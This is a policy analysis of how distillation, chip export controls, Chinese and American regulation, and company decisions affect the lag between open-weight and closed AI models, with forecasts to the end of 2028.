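In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave a more specific reply to the White House's accusation that the company had distilled American models, including Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. He said Fable 5 had been public for only about 15 days when Kimi K3 launched, far too short a time to train a frontier model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against a large role for Fable 5, but it does not rule out distillation from older Claude models, which had been available much longer.

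### How much distillation explains

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic's first allegations. It calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges might have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used only 20 billion in a comparable stage of its training. If Anthropic's September figures are right, DeepSeek later made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks, too many to call negligible. Volume is only a rough guide to how much a model gains, though, because training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and researchers cannot easily predict when.

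By August, Lambert was arguing in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training. He expects it to help most when a model enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where American developers are far ahead. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers who build open training data have found that a smaller model's answers sometimes work better.

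Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese developers would manage without American models. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from copied reasoning, though this was less efficient. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies could do the same, but they distil American models instead because it is cheaper.

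All of these commentators have something at stake. Anthropic sells closed models and supports export controls, Beren's company Zyphra uses distillation, and Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models. Still, the sceptics make a convincing case that Chinese progress would not stop without access to Claude. They are less convincing that it would not slow down, since Beren accepts that the alternatives to distillation cost more. Lambert himself wrote in February that distillation probably explained "a large portion" of how open models constantly catch up, even if its importance was declining.

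Developers also distil from open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's licence for Kimi allowed this, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals from using their models this way.

### Models withheld from the public

Rivals cannot distil a model, meaning train their own models on its answers, until they can use it. If a closed developer finishes a model in January but does not sell access until July, rivals lose six months in which they could have distilled it. They can still distil older models and do their own research in the meantime, so the delay should set them back by less than six months. They can also distil one another's models, but this cannot give them a skill that none of those models has.

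Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers weak evidence that restricting access reduces misuse. Nearly all of the misuse it describes involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of distillation, involved the more advanced Fable or Mythos models. But those models were also newer, so there had been less time to misuse them.

Withholding a model may not stop open developers from matching some of its skills. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it at attacks on single software flaws. If that skill came from further training, as Z.ai claims, open developers may not need to train on a stronger model's outputs for skills such as programming and hacking, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked. Withholding a model might slow them more in biology, where checking an answer can require laboratory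 work.

Closed developers can also make the models they sell harder to distil. Google began hiding Gemini's detailed reasoning from users, probably for this reason. Anthropic checks some customers' identities more strictly and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Determined rivals can respond by opening new accounts. Anthropic says one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

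Closed developers would lose a lot of revenue if they stopped selling access altogether, and Interconnects doubts that any leading company would do so. If they did stop, independent developers would suffer more than large technology companies with their own data, according to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. This would matter for open weights because Moonshot and Z.ai, the companies that still publish their strongest models, are among the smaller ones.

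### Chips and export controls

US export controls limit which advanced AI chips Chinese companies can buy. When DeepSeek released a strong model trained with relatively little compute, some people concluded that the controls had failed. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers made up for missing chips partly by distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs, and that they need advanced chips to do this on a large scale.

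The second part of that argument is weaker. Claude runs on servers outside the Chinese companies' control, so they need few chips of their own to collect its answers, though they do need chips to train on those answers afterwards. Lambert's newsletter describes access to closed models as a way to get more compute without buying hardware, and a much easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

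Chips matter even more if the sceptics are right about distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate a huge number of its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes up most of the compute. As reinforcement learning grows in importance, Chinese developers would suffer less from losing access to American models and more from losing access to chips.

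Despite export controls, Chinese developers can still smuggle chips, rent them abroad through cloud companies or use domestic ones. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that Alibaba trained a new Qwen model with chips it developed itself. This could be an important sign that the controls are losing their effect, depending on how much of the training ran on those chips and how they compare in cost with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the controls and the difficulty of expanding domestic production to keep Chinese developers from narrowing the gap much for two or three years, but is less certain about what happens after that.

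Export controls do not apply to open developers in the United States, some of whom could spend far more on open-weight models than they do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about a thirteenth of the compute it used for GPT-5. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI at launch, when the best open-weight model scored 149.9. If Meta had published the weights that day, the best open-weight score would have risen by about 5 points without any change in chip supply.

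### If closed developers' compute advantage grows

Epoch AI estimates that the compute advantage of leading American developers over Chinese ones has probably not changed much. It could soon grow, because American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

A simple model shows how much this could matter. If an open developer catches up only by waiting for methods to improve, and distillation reduces the compute it needs, then:

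lag in years = log(compute ratio ÷ saving from distillation) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

With the rough tenfold yearly gain estimated above and an assumed threefold saving from distillation, the lags would be:

| Closed developers' compute advantage | Lag without distillation | Lag with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 20 times | 16 months | 10 months |
| 30 times | 18 months | 12 months |

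The six months in the first row is close to the measured lag, but both inputs are uncertain, so the match doesn't prove the model is right. If the yearly gain were fourfold instead of tenfold, the first row would be 20 and 10 months. The tenfold figure may also include some benefit from distillation, if DeepSeek distilled more heavily over time.

The lag in this model grows slowly as the compute ratio rises. Doubling the ratio adds a one-time increase of less than four months, so the lag keeps growing only if closed developers keep increasing their advantage. This could explain why open models have stayed closer than Lambert expected given how much more the leading American companies can spend. He thinks a lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely future. If open developers lost a threefold saving from distillation, that would add almost six months to the lag, about as much as tripling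 the compute ratio.

In the model, better methods reach everyone at the same time. This assumption would fail if closed developers used their best private AI models to speed up their own research. They would then have better methods as well as more chips, and the lag could grow even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

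## Government decisions that could stop or encourage releases

China's government could slow releases of the strongest open-weight models more than any other government, because Chinese companies publish most of them. In October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the weights of very large or highly ranked models, though it would automatically approve open releases. The proposal was still a draft in early December, and Chinese companies had kept publishing models since it appeared. By then, a new US rule on renting chips abroad was the more immediate threat to their next models.

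### Why decisions in Beijing matter so much

Chinese developers set every open-model record on the ECI between the end of 2024 and May 2026. In July, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Chinese developers supplied practically all up-to-date open language models. The world has become a little less dependent on them since then, because Meta, Mistral and Reflection have all published large models.

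If Chinese companies stopped publishing, everyone would keep the models already released, but the best open-weight model would not improve until someone elsewhere published a better one. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about 5 points behind the best Chinese open-weight model. If American developers had kept improving and publishing at a rate of 14 points a year, they would have needed about four months to catch up to that model. They might have progressed more slowly, though, without Chinese models to learn from.

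Chinese officials can already stop a release, by law or by other means. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to welcome these releases, since open models spread Chinese technology abroad, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on American companies' prices.

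Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the Chinese government to clamp down on open-weight models. Chinese internet platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they post, and the best models need expensive hardware, so anyone using one to organise a revolt would probably leave a trail. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason.

### From the legal experts' meeting to the October draft

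In May 2026, a group of Chinese legal experts met to discuss rules for open-source AI. They proposed that developers of basic tools file a simple notice and that more advanced technologies go through a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or release them only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the proposal did not bind the government.

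Meanwhile, the commerce ministry was meeting with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 8 July, cited three people familiar with the talks. Two said participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials had also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. Officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models.

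Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, in the second of his four main points, and ended the speech with a warning about loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

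Officials started work on the October draft in the first half of the year, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* also reports that the account quoted two Beijing lawyers who had compared the draft with a version from a few months earlier. They said the ministry had adopted several of the companies' suggestions. The July meetings were therefore probably part of the same consultation, and the companies seem to have won some changes.

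### Which models the draft covers

The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies cannot export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list and need a licence to export those on its restricted list, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that most additions in recent years have concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries.

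A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it had at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranked in the global top 10 for certain capabilities

The compute condition would not cover any Chinese model released by 20 October. The largest used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

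Some Chinese models already meet the size condition. ChinaTalk found four with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models were still below 2 trillion, but ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed it. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could avoid the condition by making a model slightly smaller, although the model might then perform worse.

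The ranking condition is the broadest and least clear. It extends to safety, training efficiency and usage, and the ministry has not said whose rankings count. GLM-5.2 was too small to meet the size condition but would probably have met the ranking condition, since it ranked among the world's top three on leading benchmarks in July.

The ranking applies at the time of export, and a model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking yet. But Moonshot and Z.ai usually sell access to a model before publishing its weights, so it could enter the top 10 in the two weeks between and need a licence that it would not have needed if the weights had been published on the first day.

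News reports and lawyers describe the conditions differently. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times applies the size and ranking conditions to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists training on important data as a separate ground for control. The law firm's reading covers more models, and under it a 2-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever its training data.

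### How the draft treats open releases

A covered model's treatment depends on how it reaches users abroad. The table combines the commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), with the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Route to users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already public | No control |
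| New open release | Licence, with automatic approval |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Licence, possibly with automatic approval |
| Weights installed on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Online service, app or light version on a device | No control |

Taken literally, these rules favour publication over private deals. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a covered model for one foreign customer, but it could publish the same weights worldwide with automatic approval. Once published, the weights would no longer be subject to the control. The rules make more sense as a way for officials to learn of each release in advance than as a way to keep technology in China.

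The practical value of automatic approval is uncertain. The ministry says exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company files, but it has not published all the details. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that the practical meaning was unclear. He also expects the new requirements to delay or prevent some partnerships with foreign cloud companies. That would be inconvenient for customers who could still download a 2-trillion-parameter model but cannot run it themselves.

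Automatic approval applies only to technologies that need a licence. The draft also bans the export of six AI technologies, including models trained on China's "core data", a more sensitive category than important data, and certain tools that generate malicious code. A developer could therefore not export a model trained on core data by promising to publish it.

### The position in December 2026

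Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministry does not seem to have issued a final version by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposed amendment.

One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register exports of any listed technology with the ministry beforehand, and must judge for themselves whether a technology is listed. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It is unclear whether the requirement covers publishing weights, because the rules mainly describe sales, licences and changes of ownership. But the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

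At least two companies registered anyway. Within a week, the account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so and had completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models. MiniMax said that this covered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Registration is not a licence, although The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called it approval. The quick completion shows only that officials did not delay these two companies.

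The draft also gives companies with large models nearly ready a reason to publish them before the final rules arrive, because technology that is already public would be exempt. A cluster of Chinese releases in late 2026 could therefore be a reaction to the draft rather than a sign that the technology is advancing faster.

### Preparing to restrict, or keeping the option

Some observers think China is moving towards restrictions. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) in July that as the risks of open-weight models approached those of Mythos, China might find the models too dangerous to release, as the United States had. The draft gives this view some support, since it would put the weights of the largest models under export control for the first time. On 30 November the ministry also imposed a licence requirement on exports of some humanoid robots. An analyst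 quoted in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) sees a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker attack skills after the draft appeared. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release. Officials and companies had reason for concern, because the security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

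The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft differently. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, she argues that the government is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. Automatic approval, the exemption for public technology and the quick registrations all fit this reading. So does the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the draft, and was not stopped even though the model is well over the size threshold.

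In July, Webster suggested watching for a company closing its top model after previously publishing it, and for evidence that developers were building government-required limits into open models. By late November something resembling each had happened, with the closing of Qwen4-Max and the weaker cyber skills of open models, but neither is convincing evidence of government pressure. Alibaba had closed two flagships before the ministry's meetings became public, then published Qwen3.8-Max after them, so its decisions do not closely follow the government's moves. There is also no evidence that officials ordered the reductions in cyber skills. Developers may have wanted to avoid falling under the proposed ban on malicious-code tools, or to avoid bad publicity if their models were used in an attack.

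Thorbecke's reading fits the evidence better so far, but the same rules would serve either purpose. Once companies routinely register each release, officials can remove automatic approval for the most capable models without designing a new system. China has used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before. In 2020, according to The Business Times, it added algorithms to the catalogue after Washington told TikTok to sell its American business or face a ban.

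The final rules should show which reading is right. If they drop automatic approval for open releases, or exclude the top-ranked models from it, that would be strong evidence that restrictions are coming. A long, unexplained delay in releasing a model whose developer had promised the weights would also be strong evidence.

Even a strict restriction on releases would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier open-weight models in circulation, and people could keep fine-tuning them, including for attacks. The restriction could delay the next gain in capability only until a developer elsewhere published an equally strong model.

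### US limits on rented chips

The US government can also affect Chinese releases by making new models harder to train. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed much of a gap in its chip controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Suppliers now need permission to sell such chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The limit is roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

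A rough calculation shows how tight that is. Assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second:

- Kimi K2.5's training run (5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP): about 200 days
- A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the largest Chinese run so far: almost two years

A company limited to 330 chips could still fine-tune models or train small ones, but it could not train a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time. Chinese companies can still use chips inside China, and the department considers requests for permission case by case. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

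If Moonshot lost all overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with the company cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips, but Chinese-made chips are still in short supply.

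Longer intervals between releases increase a developer's average lag, even if each new model is as competitive at release as before. If a developer goes from releasing every six months to every 12, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six, so its average lag grows by three months. The lag of the best open-weight models overall would grow by less if other companies published strong models in the meantime.

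Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was behind schedule. One of its sources said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had taken effect only a week earlier, when a model due in November should have finished most of its training. The rule may therefore be a better explanation for any further delay than for the initial one.

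The rule reduces what Chinese developers can train but does not restrict what they may publish. If they run short of chips to serve their customers, it could give them another reason to release models openly. But any delay to the next generation of models would delay both the open and the closed versions.

### American and European support for open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models. It described them as useful to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and as a way to spread American technology abroad. The plan proposed giving start-ups and universities better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its models.

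Access to computing power helps developers who cannot afford it, but the American companies with the strongest models keep them closed for commercial and safety reasons, and the plan did not change those reasons. It probably had little to do with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss two weeks later, because training and testing such a model takes much longer than two weeks. The plan could matter more to universities and smaller companies, but their models would have to improve a great deal to replace Chinese ones among the strongest open models.

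American support may also stop at some level of capability. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of certain closed models (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. But in June 2026 it banned foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both models offline because Anthropic could not identify foreign nationals in real time. The administration later lifted the controls on Fable.

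Publishing a model's weights would make them available to every foreign national with an internet connection. An American company releasing an open model as capable as Mythos could therefore reasonably expect the government to object. Webster points out that nobody has seen how the government would react, because the leading American companies don't publish their best models.

European governments support open models mainly to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies. Mistral is the most successful example, but public money also goes to smaller projects. The European Union helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that began work in February 2025 on open models for European languages. Its total budget was €37.4 million, while Moonshot alone reportedly raised about $2 billion. A budget of that size can produce useful models for languages that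 large companies neglect, but those models will not replace the Chinese ones at the open frontier.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The US government has also considered limiting domestic use of Chinese models. The broadest proposal, in July 2026, was to ban American firms from using them, which prompted the open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others. The Department of Homeland Security's much narrower October order applied to DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

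A general ban could end Z.ai's business of offering its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. Large American companies would probably comply, which would send some customers to Meta, Nvidia or Reflection and give those three more reason to release open-weight models. A ban could also protect users from hidden flaws or political bias in Chinese models.

The ban would do much less to prevent misuse, because the weights would remain available on servers abroad and on the computers of people who had already downloaded them. American security teams would comply, but criminals and foreign governments would have no reason to. Depending on its terms, the ban could have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM to defend itself in July.

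## Forecasts of open-weight releases to the end of 2028

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If recent growth continues, an open-weight model will probably match its overall score in spring 2027, which would put open models six to nine months behind closed ones. That lag could grow to a year or more by the end of 2028 if American companies increase their advantage in chips, or shrink if those companies slow down. These forecasts warrant caution because the most accurate past ones mainly repeated plans that companies had already announced.

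### What CFG expected in July 2025

Özcan and colleagues gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their expectations precisely. They were right about OpenAI, which released gpt-oss six days after the date on CFG's report, and about Mistral, which published the weights of Large 4 in 2026. Neither forecast was difficult, since OpenAI had already announced its model and Mistral had just reaffirmed its policy. Mistral's policy never covered all its models. Epoch AI's table lists Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, as available only through a hosted service.

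OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for safety tests, and Özcan and colleagues thought this might set a precedent. It is unclear whether it did. Z.ai later delayed GLM-5.3, also citing safety tests, and two government institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but both companies acted voluntarily.

CFG expected Alibaba and DeepSeek to keep publishing stronger models, though it wondered whether the Chinese government might object. DeepSeek did so, while Alibaba published some flagships and withheld others, as it had before CFG's report. For example, Epoch AI's table lists Qwen2.5-Max, from January 2025, as closed. The government proposed export licences 15 months after the report, with automatic approval for open releases, so CFG was right to leave open the question of whether it would object.

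The clear error concerned Meta. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) described it as consistently favouring open release on ideological grounds, but a little over eight months later Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta's stated beliefs did not reliably indicate what it would do once it had a strong model to sell. CFG has since written that Meta keeps its most advanced systems closed, and it now explains Meta's open releases by strategic interest.

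The United States has not adopted the capability limit on open release that CFG thought possible, but Meta and OpenAI have each followed a similar policy of its own.

### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In *Prediction* (around June 2026), Dborin plotted how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin explained why he doubted this result.

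On that day, open models were still months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis score, which keeps a common scale over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

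The Intelligence Index also showed a gap, but reports differ on its size. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference of 18 points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the difference at 11 to 12 points. Settings may explain part of the discrepancy. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the leading closed models tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum effort, which would still put them 15 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

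A straight line fails here partly because the lag drops suddenly with each strong open release, so the slope depends heavily on where the line starts and ends. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show how much:

| Line drawn through | Lag at release | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) and Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 71 days, then 95 | Never |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 130 days, then 64 | July 2028 |
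| Kimi K3 (July 2026) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 95 days, then 64 | May 2027 |

Fitting a line to many points, as Dborin did, reduces but does not remove this problem. The line also continues below zero, which would mean that open models reached each new level before closed ones. Open developers keep up partly by copying the leader, and copying cannot put them ahead.

Dborin also repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks, and the average stayed almost flat at just under five months. The shrinking lag on the combined index therefore largely reflected progress in coding. Cloutier and colleagues also object to projecting the gap from any single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was created.

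The flat average has been a better forecast than the line. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it at launch, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index, was about six months behind when it came out on 1 December.

### Other published forecasts

State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicts that a leading AI company will return to publishing its best models to gain favour with the Trump administration. Unusually, it also states the criteria for judging the prediction. A major lab must release, or promise to release, an open-weight model at or near the frontier, and explicitly justify the decision on grounds of American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national strategy. OpenAI's gpt-oss does not count, because it came out before the prediction and was well below the frontier.

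Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, comes closest to the prediction. Meta at least promoted it in national terms, as the most capable American open-weight model, but had announced the stronger, closed Wonder three days earlier. The prediction seems half right at best, because it included American companies' return to open weights but not their decision to keep their best models closed.

State of AI also lists a prediction that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. On the ECI, which covers more than reasoning, this happened in July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.8 to o1's 142.8.

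Forecasts of the lag itself are less precise. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. It compared this with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. The article does not explain the nine-month figure, though it matches the top of the range that Lambert considers most likely. Neither forecast comes with a probability or a named index, so Tom's Hardware and Mozilla could both claim to have been right.

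### When an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI. The best open-weight score in Epoch AI's May 2026 table was 151.6, for Kimi K2.6 in April. At the open frontier's long-run rate of 14 points a year, the wait would be:

(167 − 151.6) ÷ 14 = 1.1 years

That gives a date in late May 2027, but the method's past accuracy would have depended on when someone used it. At the end of 2024, a forecaster starting from DeepSeek-V3 and the growth rate up to then would have expected an open model to match 150, GPT-5's eventual score, in mid-March 2026. Kimi K2.6 did so on 20 April, five weeks later. A forecaster who waited for R1 in January 2025 would have measured faster growth from a higher starting point and predicted August 2025, eight months too early.

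Kimi K2.6 is no longer the best open-weight model. Thezvi's *On Kimi K3* reports that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, which suggests that growth stayed steady up to July. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be further ahead. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index.

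If the ECI gave the same result, an open-weight model would already have reached 167 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and growth since April would have averaged 28 points a year, twice the long-run rate. A score that high is unlikely, because open-weight models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. Artificial Analysis has also changed its index since October, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did slightly worse on the newly added benchmarks. An ECI score somewhat above the trend is more plausible.

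The table shows when an open-weight model would reach 167 at different rates of growth. The two scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro are assumptions. The lower one is roughly on trend, and the higher one is about halfway between the trend and Astra.

| Starting point | 10 points a year | 14 points a year | 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 | November 2027 | May 2027 | January 2027 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 159 | August 2027 | June 2027 | March 2027 |
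| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 163 | March 2027 | February 2027 | January 2027 |

How long open-weight models have taken to match closed ones provides a check that does not depend on a growth rate. Epoch AI's table includes seven closed models that set records between September 2024 and October 2025 and were later matched by an open-weight model. The wait averaged 6.6 months, ranging from 4.0 months for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4 for OpenAI's o3. If the wait for Astra falls in the same range, counting from 3 September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between early January and mid-June 2027. The average wait would end in late March.

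Spring 2027 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for general capability. Going by the slowest row of the table, it could take until late 2027, especially if the new American limits on rented chips delay the next Chinese flagship models.

### When open-weight models might match the newest cyber capabilities

AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities gives a forecast that can already be checked. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so an open-weight model should have matched its cyber capabilities between August and November.

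Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on single software flaws, the model completed almost as many attacks as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks cost about $1,000 per attack.

The forecast seems to have set too early a date for whole attacks on a network, since Kimi K3 fell well short of the strongest American models and, in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind. AISI had cautioned against applying its estimate of the lag to Mythos Preview, and an average lag from a period of ordinary progress may underestimate how long open-weight models take to match an unusually large jump.

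The same range applied to GPT-6 Astra gives January to April 2027, and Irregular's eight months would put whole attacks in May. Open-weight models could arrive later than this because OpenAI restricts access to its models' strongest attack skills, which makes them harder to distil, and because several Chinese developers have begun to remove such skills from the models they publish. But computers can check whether an attack on a single flaw works, so a developer that wanted this capability could train for it without copying Astra.

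There is perhaps a 60% chance, roughly estimated, that an open-weight model will match Astra on single flaws by the end of April 2027, and perhaps a 25% chance that one will match it on whole attacks. The lower figure is little reassurance for software makers, since attackers can combine a model that is good at single flaws with their own skills.

### Four scenarios to the end of 2028

Past growth is a weaker guide after 2027, because a few decisions by governments and companies could change the pace of releases. The table compares four possible futures on the three measures of pace. A "strong" release is an open-weight model within 5 points of the open record. The figures are judgements based on the trends above, on the assumption that each change happens alone.

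| Scenario | Strong open releases a year | Open frontier at end of 2028 (ECI) | Lag at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present conditions last | About 12 | 189 | 6 to 9 months |
| China restricts its strongest weights | Far fewer at first | 186 | 9 to 12 months |
| Closed developers pull ahead | About 12 | 182 | 12 to 15 months |
| Closed developers all pause for six months | About 12 | Up to 189 | 0 to 3 months |

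At a guess, the scenario in which closed developers pull ahead has a 40% chance of best describing 2027 and 2028, compared with 35% for present conditions, 15% for Chinese restrictions and 10% for a long pause. The first scenario gets the highest probability because the American chip rule is already in force, while the Chinese proposal still approves open releases automatically.

**Present conditions last.** Both frontiers keep rising by about 14 points a year. The shorter lag in the table comes from the stricter measurement of early 2026, and the longer lag comes from projecting open models towards Astra. An early sign would be Moonshot and Z.ai publishing the weights of their next flagships within about two weeks of selling access to them. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 is likely to be one of the first tests.

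If China restricted its strongest weights, the best open-weight models would probably stop improving for about three months while American developers caught up. This estimate is based on Raschka's figures, in which closed models passed the scores of Amazon Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro 84 days apart. Catching up could take longer if American developers felt less pressure to publish once their main competitors stopped releasing their best models.

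Users of small models would have alternatives sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, already ties with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index. But Google had not released a successor to its open Gemma 4 models since April. The clearest early sign would be final export rules from Beijing that exclude top-ranked models from automatic approval.

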